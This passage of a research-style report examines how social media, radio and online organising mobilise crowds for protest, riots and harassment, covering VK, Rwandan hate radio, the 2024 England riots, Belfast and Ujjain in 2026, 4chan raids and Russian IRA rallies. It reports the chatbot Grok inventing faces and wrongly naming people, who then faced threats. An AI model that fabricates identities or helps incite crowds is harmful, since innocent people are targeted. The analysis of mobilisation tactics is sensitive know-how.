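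The repair is reasonable, but the researchers chose it after seeing the corrected version fail. They also showed that adding random noise to one of the distances restores the result. This is weak support, because noise makes any control variable less effective and could restore a false relationship as easily as a true one. Comparing cities without the instrument gives a rise of only about half a percentage point for 10% more users. The evidence that VK increased protest is moderately good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

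VK probably helped people who were already dissatisfied to find and join one another. In about two-thirds of the cities with protests, people had set up VK groups or events where anyone with an account could learn the details of the protest. VK does not seem to have turned people against the government and, if anything, increased support for the ruling party. Its effect on protest was larger in big cities, where organising is harder, and appeared only above a certain level of VK use. In the larger cities, protests were smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both networks.

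In a later summary, *Social media and protest participation* (2023), the same economists caution that the protests took the government by surprise, and that a government that expects protests can censor or manipulate the network. They add that easier coordination may also aid extremism and hate crime.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees rose more in German municipalities with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar ones. This could be because people in those places were already more hostile, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at what happened during major Facebook and internet outages.

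To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that in a week of angry posts, attacks rise from two to six in a group of towns with many Facebook users, and from two to three in a group with few. In another equally angry week, Facebook goes down in the first group, and attacks there rise only to three, the same as in the second group. The towns' underlying hostility did not change between the two weeks, so it cannot explain why the gap closed.

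In their 2019 draft, Müller and Schwarz wrote that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime. The published abstract omits that phrase. Other checks were consistent with the outage result. The effect was weaker when other news distracted people, and posts unrelated to refugees did not predict attacks. The main objection is that the outage comparison may depend on few incidents, because major outages are uncommon and so are attacks in any one town. An internet outage also cuts off messaging and news sites, not just Facebook. Even if the correlation disappears completely during outages, that does not show what share of all attacks Facebook caused.

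Some further support comes from Germany's NetzDG, a since-repealed law that required large platforms to remove illegal content quickly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Radio, a much older medium, carried calls to exterminate the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Hutu extremists had founded the station, RTLM, and once they seized power it became in effect the government's voice. The genocide killed between 500,000 and a million people.

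*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. It compares villages whose reception differed because hills blocked the signal in some of them, which had little to do with politics. Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for individual violence. An increase of one standard deviation in a village's RTLM coverage raised participation by 12–13%. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect. He attributed about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

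The broadcasts accounted for a much larger share of militia violence than of individual violence. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that they added about 6,000 militia participants in villages that received the signal, and 16,000 more as those villages influenced their neighbours. Together these make up 29% of everyone prosecuted for organised violence. The other 29,000 or so participants attributed to the broadcasts make up only 7% of those prosecuted for individual violence, which showed no sign of spreading between villages.

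The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, gave radio a more limited role. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, Straus concluded that RTLM instigated some acts of violence, spurred on certain key people, helped elites to coordinate and reinforced what people were hearing locally. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because even Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that nine in ten participants would have taken part without the station. The interviews also suggest that the militia effect could have spread through a few local leaders who were persuaded by the broadcasts, then went to neighbouring villages and recruited people face to face.

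A more basic objection is that radio coverage only approximates listening. Some people in villages with a good signal had no radio, and people elsewhere could hear about the broadcasts from others. The prosecution records count participants, not killings. The estimate also cannot separate the effect of the station's rhetoric from that of the state's authority, because RTLM made clear that the government wanted the killings and would not punish them. The same words from a private group would probably have had less effect.

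### Ten balloons in nine hours

New media may also change how quickly a crowd forms. In 2009 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) placed ten red weather balloons at undisclosed sites across the continental United States and challenged teams to find them all. A senior intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes, with the help of almost 4,400 people it had recruited in about 36 hours.

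Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, explain how the team paid for help. It allotted $4,000 to each balloon. The finder would receive $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on up the chain. Someone d steps above the finder would receive

$4,000 ÷ 2^(d + 1).

Suppose Rosa recruits Sam and Tariq. Sam recruits Uma, who finds a balloon. Uma gets $2,000, Sam $1,000 and Rosa $500. Tariq recruits Vera, who recruits Will, who finds another balloon. Will gets $2,000, Vera $1,000, Tariq $500 and Rosa $250. Rosa earns $750 without finding a balloon. The payments in a chain add up to less than $4,000 however long it grows, so the team could not overspend.

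If only finders won prizes, telling a friend about the hunt would create a rival. Under the MIT rule, each recruit gave the recruiter another chance of being paid, and the finder still got $2,000 no matter who had recruited whom. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) adds that an ordinary referral bonus encourages people to tell only those who might be interested themselves, whereas the MIT rule also gave them a reason to tell people who might know someone interested. Even if the team paid out its whole $40,000, that was only about $9 per recruit, so curiosity and publicity probably mattered too.

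Referrals did not keep the crowd growing by themselves. The recruits formed 845 separate trees, each starting with a person who had come to the team directly, and the average recruit brought in 0.8 others. When each person brings in fewer than one more, the chains eventually die out. The average size of a tree is then

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 people,

and 845 trees of five make about 4,200, close to the actual total. In an earlier newsletter campaign that Pickard and colleagues use for comparison, the figure was 0.26, which gives only 1.35 people per tree. The MIT scheme multiplied its starters much more effectively, but it still needed hundreds of them. A few very active recruiters also did much of the work, and the largest tree had 602 people.

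Rewards of this kind give people a reason to cheat. A finder who invents a recruit and reports the balloon under the invented name collects $3,000 instead of $2,000, and each additional invented recruit brings the total closer to $4,000. Pickard and colleagues saw no successful case, perhaps because the contest ended before people thought of it. False sightings were a problem in practice, and the team had to separate them from the real ones.

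*Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a retrospective on the challenge, cites later work that makes the result look less repeatable. One of these studies, *Limits of Social Mobilization*, simulated the hunt and placed the MIT team's success near the limit of what referrals can achieve. Success depended on very well-connected people who were willing to recruit far from home, and even then the risk of failure was considerable. DARPA's 2012 CLIQR challenge, a hunt for coded posters, ended without a winner. In the agency's earlier Shredder Challenge, a contest to reassemble shredded documents, saboteurs joined one team's online crowd and undid its work.

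The balloon hunt shows that a well-publicised team can reach thousands of people in a day and a half. It is weaker evidence about dangerous action, because people had nothing to lose by signing up and didn't need to see others take a risk first.

### Strangers, friends and grievances

Much of the effect in the voting and radio studies passed from one person or place to another. Friends accounted for about four-fifths of the additional votes in the first Facebook experiment and two-thirds in the second. In Rwanda, the influence of neighbouring villages accounted for nearly three-quarters of the militia participants that the radio station added, but less than a third of all the participants it added. A researcher who counted only the people a message reached directly would have missed most of the additional votes and militia participants.

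The average effect is also a poor guide to the effect in a particular place. In Russia, VK made no visible difference where few people used it. In Rwanda, RTLM broadcast to a country at war, with militias organised down to the village. In both countries, the grievance and many of the people ready to act on it were already there before the message arrived. A tool that raises participation by a fifth of a percentage point on average might have no effect in most towns and a large effect in a few, and a test on a general sample could easily miss those few.

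The two Facebook reminders may be the most relevant comparison for an AI system. A system that writes to a million strangers resembles the reminder without pictures of friends, which made no measurable difference to voter turnout. To have more effect, the system would probably have to work through people's friends or convince people that it was a friend.

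## What did online organising contribute to recent riots?

Most crowds, even angry ones, go home without hurting anybody. So an organiser who wants a riot has to do more than gather a crowd, and how much more depends on why crowds turn violent.

### Why some gatherings turn violent

Psychologists have mostly discarded the idea of the mindless mob because rioters turned out to be quite selective about their targets. The idea is associated with the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued in *The Crowd* (1895) that people in a crowd lose their individual judgement and catch one another's emotions like a disease. If he were right, gathering and exciting people would be enough to make them attack whatever was nearest.

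A well-known example comes from the St Pauls district of Bristol, where a police raid on a café set off a riot in April 1980. The crowd fought the police but mostly left homes alone, and it did not chase officers far beyond the edge of the district. The social psychologist Stephen Reicher interviewed people who had been there and argued that the rioters saw themselves as the people of St Pauls defending their neighbourhood. In his account, this shared identity made the police an acceptable target and put the neighbours' houses off limits.

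Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury later extended this social identity account to explain how a peaceful crowd can become violent. Suppose 500 people march against a factory closure and 20 of them want to fight the police. The other marchers disapprove and hold the 20 back. Then officers charge the whole march with batons. Marchers who had done nothing wrong now think the police are acting illegitimately, feel they are on the same side as the 20, and stop restraining them. Some who had not come looking for violence also start fighting, because they expect the rest of the crowd to back them up.

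Stott and his colleagues found some support for this account at the 2004 European football championship in Portugal. In the host cities, officers kept riot squads out of sight and talked to supporters, and England fans caused little trouble. The serious disorder among England fans happened in an Algarve resort policed by a different force that had not adopted this approach. A resort at night differs from a host city in other ways too, such as how much people have drunk, so the comparison is only suggestive. Much of the other evidence comes from participants' descriptions, which may make a riot sound more principled than it was. The account is also better at explaining whom a crowd attacks than why it formed on a particular day.

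The same online post might start a riot in one town but not in another, partly because some towns have experienced instigators. The political scientist Paul Brass, who spent decades studying violence between Hindus and Muslims in northern India, described "institutionalised riot systems" in which certain people keep tension alive between riots, spread rumours after an incident, and bring out men who will fight. Another political scientist, Ashutosh Varshney, found that Indian cities were more peaceful where Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, unions and clubs, whose members could quash a rumour before anyone acted on it.

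Online activity can give potential rioters someone to blame, a time and place to meet, confidence that others will come, and a target. Recent riots in England, Northern Ireland and India differ in how much of this came from the internet.

### England after the Southport killings

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls in a knife attack in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. Within hours people were sharing the claim online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). Police announced the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could release because the suspect was under 18 and details such as his earlier conviction might have prejudiced a trial. Police and prosecutors discussed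 publishing his religious background but did not. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) that the lack of information "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow".

Rioting began in Southport on the evening of 30 July and continued in other towns until 7 August. Some crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

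The false name helped people decide whom to blame, but the information gap explains only part of what followed. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the suspect, who came from Cardiff. The most widespread disorder took place the weekend after that, when anybody could look up the correction. Perhaps many rioters did not believe it. The rumour may also have turned people against Muslims and migrants in general, so that the truth about one attacker no longer mattered to them, or people joining by the weekend may have had other reasons.

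Organisers used social media and encrypted messaging to arrange protests and riots, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. People also posted calls to violence on the major platforms, and the committee thought recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, had "seemingly" amplified some of them. The organising does not appear to have been centralised. In *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* (May 2025), HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police and fire services, reported no conclusive evidence that any specific group or network had planned and co-ordinated the disorder. The inspectors, who drew on more than 210 interviews and 4,370 pieces of evidence, blamed the incitement mostly on disaffected individuals, influencers and groups, and found that most participants lived nearby.

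In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell (2026) gives organised extremists a larger role, writing that they exploited the rumours to mobilise anti-Muslim protests. This is partly compatible with the inspectors' account, since extremists can advertise a protest without controlling who comes or what the crowd does. The inspectors' further finding that people's involvement was mainly unrelated to their ideology or political views is harder to accept, because crowds in different towns repeatedly targeted mosques and asylum hotels. Rioters didn't need a worked-out ideology to choose those targets, but they needed some idea of who the enemy was, and posts about the killings were full of such ideas.

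The inspectors concluded that the disorder had complex causes, but that the speed and volume of online content had "further fuelled" its spread. However, the Children's Commissioner for England spoke to children under arrest, and their accounts did not support the view that online misinformation was behind the riots. The Free Speech Union (2025), a campaign group that opposes restrictions on speech, emphasised this finding. People who have just been arrested may not describe their motives accurately, and children are not typical of all rioters. Even if all the children told the truth, the rumour could still have mattered. On Granovetter's account, a boy might join because 60 others are already throwing bricks, without having read anything online. The rumour may have drawn the first of those 60, and interviewing the boy would not show whether it did.

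*Policing Took Action* (2025), a statement by the National Police Chiefs' Council, reports 1,840 arrests and 1,103 people charged. These figures give a rough lower bound on the scale of the trouble, since they leave out rioters whom police never caught. They also can't show how much online organising contributed, because they do not separate people who followed an online call from people who were passing by.

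Online footage of riots may help explain why the disorder spread from town to town. Munk, in *When Lies Go Viral*, describes a feedback loop in which online falsehoods sparked violence and people then used the violence online as validation. Drury, Stott, Reicher and their colleagues had earlier proposed something similar for the riots of August 2011 in England. They argued that people elsewhere who shared the first rioters' hostility to the police saw officers losing control and felt that they could win too. A video of a riot can therefore make viewers more confident that others will turn out, even if it contains no invitation. This is a plausible explanation for 2024, but confirming it would require evidence of what people in the later towns had watched and when.

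### What AI-made material added in 2024

Stockwell describes AI-generated songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer, and pictures of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. He also traces the false information about the suspect to Channel3Now, a website that used AI to repackage trending topics as news with little human editing. Automation may have helped such a site publish quickly and look respectable. But the most consequential falsehood of the week, the suspect's made-up name, did not depend on AI, because anyone could have invented a name and posted it.

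The best available numbers on the AI-made images come from a single account on X. For *The Weaponisation of AI*, Buarque (2025) collected the account's 388 posts from 4 July to 4 August 2024, when it was spreading the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans. She and an assistant both identified 39 AI-made images that illustrated this theory or related ones. Posts with these images averaged 1.14 million views, about 44 million in total.

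Buarque's figures don't establish her conclusion that AI-made visuals can significantly increase how widely content spreads on X, because she gives no average for the account's other 349 posts. If those also averaged about a million views, the pictures made little difference, but if they averaged 100,000, the pictures made a great deal. The account had more than 530,000 followers and a verified badge, which gives posts greater prominence on X, so its ordinary posts may have done well too. The collection also began 25 days before the killings, so some of the views may have had nothing to do with Southport. View counts also don't measure how many different people saw the posts, or how many of those people went to a riot.

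Buarque's broader statement that AI played "a key role" in the riots covers recommendation algorithms as well as image generators. The case for the algorithms is stronger, since they affected the circulation of every kind of post, including those with the false name. People used the generators to make hostile material, and large audiences saw some of it. This material could have hardened people's sympathies or helped posts reach more users, but nobody has shown that it made sympathisers more willing to turn up.

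### Belfast, June 2026

The Belfast riots broke out without anyone inventing a suspect. On the evening of Monday 8 June 2026, a stabbing in north Belfast left a man in a coma. Video that appeared to show the attack spread quickly, along with unverified claims of an "attempted beheading". In *This week's unrest in Belfast was a masterclass*, McDermott (2026) says this phrase has anti-Muslim connotations.

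Protests followed on Tuesday. Raymond (2026), in *'Civil war is coming'*, reports that the far-right activist Tommy Robinson and Elon Musk, the owner of X, promoted them, along with calls to deport millions of immigrants. That night rioters destroyed homes, buses and cars, masked men raided houses, and youths burned down an immigrant's grocery shop. Online posts clearly helped to set the time for the protests and turn anger on immigrants, but promoting a protest is different from directing people to a particular family's home. People who attack homes also need to know who lives where, and neighbours can tell them that more easily than an influencer in another country.

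The preparations were public enough for police and politicians to appeal for calm hours before anyone took to the streets. McDermott, who edits a fact-checking service, started saving posts early on Tuesday because he expected to write about them afterwards, which makes his account somewhat more reliable than one based on hindsight. Still, it is an opinion column about one correct expectation. Judging how reliable the warning signs are would also require evidence from days when similar posts circulated and nobody came.

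Northern Ireland also had networks ready to use such an incident. In June 2025 an allegation that two 14-year-old Roma boys had attempted to rape a girl set off weeks of rioting in Ballymena, a town north-west of Belfast. More than 100 police officers were injured. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against the boys. Gerrard's *Trigger Events, Digital Amplification, and Anti-Immigration Mobilisation in the UK* draws on research into the riots by the Committee on the Administration of Justice, a human rights organisation in Belfast. The Committee found that people had been organising against immigration on Facebook, Telegram, TikTok and X before the allegation, and that they carried on long after the news coverage ended.

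If the same was true in Belfast a year later, the video and the famous promoters probably made an already organised minority larger and faster. Naomi Long, Northern Ireland's justice minister, complained that people who would struggle to find the city on a map had stoked the disorder. Outsiders can stoke disorder by making a local protest look like part of something much bigger, which may also persuade residents that many people will attend. But they cannot supply most of the people in the street. Gerrard's examples of AI making matters worse, chiefly chatbots that named the wrong person, come from other events, so they do not show that AI helped to gather the Belfast crowd.

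### Ujjain, September 2026

The boldest claim about AI concerns a clash in Ujjain, a city in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. On 28 September 2026, as workers removed part of the Shahi Masjid, a mosque, people threw stones at police, who fired tear gas. Kumar (2026), in *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes*, an article on a film and politics website, attributes the entire clash to a fake AI-generated video. He writes that viral clips showed the whole building coming down, when workers were removing only a small section of its outer wall.

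Established newspapers confirm that the clash happened and that police made allegations about AI, but their reporting does not support such a simple explanation. There was a real dispute over the authorities' plan to demolish part of the mosque to widen a road before the 2028 Simhastha fair, a large Hindu pilgrimage (Hindustan Times, *Protesters clash with police, stones pelted, tear gas fired*, 2026). Opponents had gathered at the mosque overnight (The New Indian Express, *Ujjain on edge as mosque removal drive sparks clashes, heavy security deployment*, 2026).

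*उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia, is the most detailed account and relies largely on the police. People began arriving on Sunday night, and the crowd grew after about eight on Monday morning as news of the work spread. On Sunday one man had asked on Instagram for as many people as possible to come to a nearby square. A video on another account asked people to reach the mosque at two in the morning. On Monday a third man posted that police had arrived with an excavator and urged everyone to come quickly. Later, people pushed through the barricades and stone-throwing began. Police believe that some of the young men came from outside the city.

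The people making these calls needed only an ordinary phone video to convey a time, a place and a sense of urgency. Police told Nai Dunia that two other accounts had posted fabricated AI content, and that posts compared the mosque with the Babri Masjid, the mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu nationalist crowd tore down in 1992. Losing an entire mosque would matter far more to worshippers than losing a ten-foot strip, so a convincing fake could have made some people more willing to come or to fight. To find out whether it did, an investigator would have to compare when each clip began to spread with when the crowd grew, since a clip posted on Monday could not have drawn people who were already there on Sunday night.

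The evidence that the clips were AI-made is also thin. Another Hindi newspaper, Jagran (2026), repeats the allegation, but it belongs to the same publishing group as Nai Dunia, and both were reporting a police case. Nobody outside the police seems to have published an examination of a particular video. The police may be right, but they were a party to the clash, and any authority benefits if people blame a clash on deception rather than on real grievances. Even the reported number of people facing a police case changed quickly. Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026) put it at seven, Mehta (2026), in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive*, put it at ten, and a day later Nai Dunia reported more than 30.

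People also disputed the demolition's legitimacy. Kumar reports that the mosque's committee had consented to the removal, and by Tuesday, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), people were taking the section down themselves under an agreement. But the state leader of AIMIM, a party that mainly represents Muslims, accused some people of having traded the mosque away to protect their businesses. Someone who believed him could oppose the demolition even knowing how small it was. The crowd's targeting of the police fits the social identity account, since the police were guarding work that many in the crowd thought illegitimate.

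### Calls that went unanswered

The table separates what online activity contributed in each place from what was already there. The entries on confidence are inferences, because nobody asked a representative sample of participants how many others they had expected to turn up.

| | England, 2024 | Belfast, 2026 | Ujjain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | A false name and religion | Video of a real stabbing, with an unverified description | The comparison with Ayodhya and, police allege, AI-made clips |
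| Time and place | Posts and private messages | Widely promoted protests | Instagram calls to come to the mosque |
| Confidence in turnout | Probably footage of earlier riots | Probably the promoters' fame | Probably the people already there overnight |
| Targets | Some online calls; many sites already well known | Immigrants in general; probably local knowledge of addresses | Little, since the dispute itself fixed the site |
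| Local conditions | Shock at the killings and existing disaffection | Existing anti-immigration networks | A real demolition and mistrust of the agreement behind it |

Online activity looks especially powerful in these cases partly because a crowd came in all of them, and calls that fail attract less study. On 7 August 2024, a widely shared list named immigration advice centres and law offices across England as targets for that evening. The people who shared it blamed the same groups as before, but few people came to attack the offices, while thousands came out to oppose the attacks. By then police had arrested hundreds of rioters and put large numbers of officers on the streets, so taking part had become riskier. Opponents could also use the list to find out where to gather.

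A large number of fake accounts can spread the kind of rumour that preceded the 2024 riots without producing a crowd. In May 2025, a driver hit people at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. Stockwell reports that inauthentic accounts, apparently hoping to earn money from the attention, produced 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. No riots followed. Police had announced the same evening that they were holding a white British man, filling the kind of information gap that had persisted after Southport. This one comparison cannot show that the announcement made the difference, because the crimes were also very different.

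## How do harassment campaigns and covert operations get strangers to act?

Rioters have to travel to a particular place, show their faces and risk arrest, whereas people can join an online harassment campaign from home under a false name. In the invented city described earlier, only 250 of the 1,000 willing people turned up. If taking part had only meant sending a message, nearly all 1,000 could have done it, and so could sympathisers in other cities.

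The burden of a harassment campaign falls almost entirely on the target. If 1,000 people each spend a minute writing an insult, the target will need almost three hours to read them all at ten seconds each. Anonymous senders still need to know whom to write to, but they have little reason to wait for others, because the first sender is about as safe as the thousandth.

### Gamergate

In August 2014 a former boyfriend of the game developer Zoë Quinn published a long account of their relationship. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan, among others, took it as evidence that Quinn had slept with a journalist in return for a good review, although the journalist had never reviewed Quinn's game. The campaign that followed became known as Gamergate. People posted Quinn's private details online, and Quinn left home after receiving threats. That October the critic Anita Sarkeesian, who made videos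 about how games portray women, cancelled a talk at Utah State University because someone had threatened a mass shooting there and the police would not keep guns out of the hall.

Gamergate had no single leader. People in forums and chat rooms proposed targets and tactics, and others joined in whatever appealed to them. Some of this was ordinary campaigning. Supporters circulated advertisers' addresses and draft complaints, and Intel withdrew its advertising from a games site that had angered them.

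Many supporters described their cause as ethics in games journalism. *Newsweek* counted the tweets with the campaign's hashtag sent to the main figures since the start of September, and found about 10,400 to Quinn and 732 to the journalist. This suggests that the crowd was much more interested in Quinn than in the reporter whose ethics were supposedly in question. The count doesn't separate abuse from argument, so it can't show how much of the campaign was harassment.

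### Detecting a raid from its timing

4chan users also organised many smaller attacks, known as raids, in which they flooded someone else's page with hostile comments. According to *You Know What to Do* (2018), a study of raids on YouTube, a raid typically starts when a user posts a video link on /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, perhaps with the comment "you know what to do". Hateful comments soon appear under the video. Raiders often return to the thread with screenshots of the target's reaction, and some share fake accounts for others to use. The thread therefore lets raiders see others taking part, as rioters can in a street.

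Explicit calls for a raid can get a user banned, so searching only for such calls would miss many raids. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, looked at timing instead. They collected the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos linked in 10,809 /pol/ threads and measured how closely the timing of each video's comments matched the timing of posts in the thread.

Suppose people post in a thread 0, 10 and 30 minutes after somebody links to a video, and comments appear under the video at 2, 12 and 32 minutes. Subtracting each post's time from each comment's time gives nine gaps:

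2, 12, 32, −8, 2, 22, −28, −18 and 2 minutes.

The gap of 2 minutes occurs three times and every other gap occurs once, so the estimated lag is 2 minutes. If the comments had nothing to do with the thread, no gap would stand out. Hine and colleagues smoothed the gaps so that near-matches counted too, and took the most common value. Because some threads last much longer than others, they expressed time as a fraction of the thread's life after the link:

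(time − time of link) ÷ (time of last post − time of link).

In the example the thread lasts 30 minutes, so the lag is 2 ÷ 30, or about 0.07.

Videos that received more hateful comments during the thread tended to have lags closer to zero. Hine and colleagues counted a comment as hateful if it contained a word from a public list of slurs. They also compared videos with a larger share of hateful comments during the thread to videos with a larger share before it. The first group had lags closer to zero, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

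Commenting peaked during the thread for 14% of the videos, compared with the 5% or so expected if the peaks had fallen at random within the period examined. Raids may not explain this difference, because people tend to link to new videos, which attract comments anyway, and a shocking news story could fill a thread and a comment section at the same moment without anybody moving from one to the other. More convincingly, videos whose comments were closely synchronized with the thread were also more likely to share many commenters with another video in the data, as they would if the same raiders kept coming back. *You Know What to Do* treats these shared commenters as serial raiders who almost certainly came from /pol/, though some may simply have been people who watch a lot of the same angry videos. This is good evidence that raids happened, but Hine and colleagues did not claim that they could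 classify any single video as a target.

A raid may need very few people. Excluding the most popular threads, the average /pol/ thread had about 15 different posters. Others may have read the thread and joined the raid without posting in it, but even 15 people could take over the comments under an obscure video.

/pol/ users had much less effect on a whole platform. In September 2016 they tried to defeat Google's planned anti-abuse software by replacing racist slurs with the names of technology companies. The word "google" soon appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate, but the burst ended within four days. On the campaign's busiest day, its most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of the about 3 million tweets in Hine and colleagues' 1% sample of public tweets, which implies roughly 500 on all of Twitter.

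### An invented face and a real man

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, shot and killed a woman named Renee Good in Minneapolis. Raiders on YouTube start with a link to their target, but the angry crowd that formed after the shooting had a video of the officer and could not see his face. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to remove the mask. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, found that Grok had made the resulting pictures from screenshots in which the mask covered the agent's face. An image generator cannot recover a face that the camera did not record, so it produces a plausible one.

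The pictures spread along with a name, Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that by the next morning people were directing their anger at at least two men of that name who had no connection to the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that he had never been to Minnesota. Another was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

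The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that an AI chose the victim. Grok supplied the face, but NPR could not establish where the name had come from. Tuquero describes the gun shop owner as resembling the picture as well as having the name, so somebody may have searched for a man who looked like it, or just guessed. In either case, people asked for the picture, spread it with the name and wrote the abuse.

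Grok played a larger part in an English case that Gerrard describes. After the killing of Henry Nowak in Southampton, footage circulated of police officers handcuffing him as he lay dying. Grok and some X users wrongly named a former officer as one of them, although she had left the force more than a year earlier. She reportedly went into hiding after threats. People also wrongly accused another officer, who had apparently been out of the country, and he too reportedly went into hiding after threats. Gerrard does not connect Grok with that second accusation, and online crowds were misidentifying people long before chatbots existed.

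Gerrard argues that AI matters here because people must identify a target before they can act together. This is plausible, since harassment is otherwise so easy that a missing name or face may be what protects someone. A chatbot can name a person within seconds, on the platform where the crowd is gathering. These two cases can't show whether this makes mistaken attacks more common, because they became known for going badly. Researchers would need to compare cases with and without such a chatbot.

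### Two rallies outside a mosque

Governments and their contractors have also tried to get strangers to act. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reports that about 400 people worked in its office in 2015, in 12-hour shifts with daily quotas of posts and comments. In an early trial that year, staff advertised free hot dogs through a Facebook event to test whether they could bring New Yorkers to a particular place. People came, and the IRA then used such events much more.

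In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used two of its Facebook pages to advertise opposing rallies outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston, Texas, both for noon on the 21st. Heart of Texas, a page that promoted the state's secession, invited people to "Stop Islamization of Texas", while United Muslims of America invited them to "Save Islamic Knowledge". Neither set of adverts mentioned the other rally. Both groups of demonstrators came, and The Texas Tribune (2017) reports that they confronted and insulted each other.

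The Houston Press reported that about ten people came to protest against Islam and 60 came to oppose them. An activist told the television station KHOU that there were about 135 counter-protesters. Nobody from Heart of Texas appeared. About 12,000 people had viewed the page's promoted event, according to Business Insider, so if a dozen of them went, one in a thousand viewers attended.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin later interviewed 14 people connected with the day, including counter-protesters, local organisers and journalists. Hendrix (2021), in *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*, reports their explanation for why the counter-protest was larger. The counter-protesters had organised in response to the Heart of Texas event and used existing activist networks to bring as many as 100 people. The researchers could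 not interview the anti-Islam protesters, so they had less evidence about why that side came. But the interviews cast doubt on the common account that the IRA assembled both crowds. The IRA chose the time and place and provoked the counter-protesters, who then organised themselves. It is unclear how many people came because of the United Muslims of America page.

One counter-protester learned of the IRA's role from a photograph of himself in the *New York Times*. He told the researchers it hardly mattered, because he had gone to oppose hateful people and those people had really been there.

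Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the committee, said the Russians had set Texans against each other for $200. That is between about $1.40 and $2.90 per demonstrator, depending on which crowd count is right, but it covers only the promotion of the two events by an organisation that already had an audience. IRA staff had spent months building the pages' large followings, and the wider operation had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month.

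Houston was also one of the IRA's more successful attempts. Facebook identified at least 130 events the agency's pages had promoted, and 62,500 users said they would attend one, an average of about 480 per event. Saying so on Facebook is much easier than going. Bellingcat's *Florida Trump Flash Mobs Organized by the Russian "Troll Factory"* (2017) found that a set of pro-Trump gatherings across Florida drew quite small crowds, and it found no sign that an anti-immigration event in Idaho took place.

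### Why the same operation changed few minds

The IRA's posts on Twitter seem to have had little effect on what people believed. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users who answered surveys in April and October 2016 and later reported how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts of every account these people followed to count how many IRA posts could have reached each of them. They checked whether people with more of these posts in their feeds had changed their views more.

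They found no meaningful relationship with opinions on eight political issues, with how far apart people thought the candidates were, or with votes. They estimated the change in support for Donald Trump at −0.18 percentage points (90% interval: −1.15 to 0.78). For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out any relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

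One reason is that few people saw much of the material. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA posts, and strong Republicans, most of whom probably supported Trump already, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

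The study has limits. Users were not randomly assigned to see the posts, some probably never looked at posts in their feeds, and the estimates depend heavily on the few people with the most exposure. The study also covers only Twitter, whereas the IRA promoted the Houston rallies on Facebook.

Even a perfect version of the study could have missed an effect like the one in Houston. If all 1,496 users had seen the Heart of Texas event and attended at the same rate of one in a thousand, one or two would have gone. They would probably have disliked Islam before and after, so their answers about policy would not have changed. The survey measured average changes in opinion, but a small rally needs only a few people who already agree and want to know where to go.

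Showing posts to committed partisans is a poor way to change an election result, because they have already made up their minds, but it is a sensible way to find a dozen people willing to stand outside a mosque with a flag. Similarly, the social network VK seems to have helped people in Russia protest without turning them against the government.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Accounts of the $200 rallies that leave out the turnout may have contributed to that belief.

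### Paying people who need not agree

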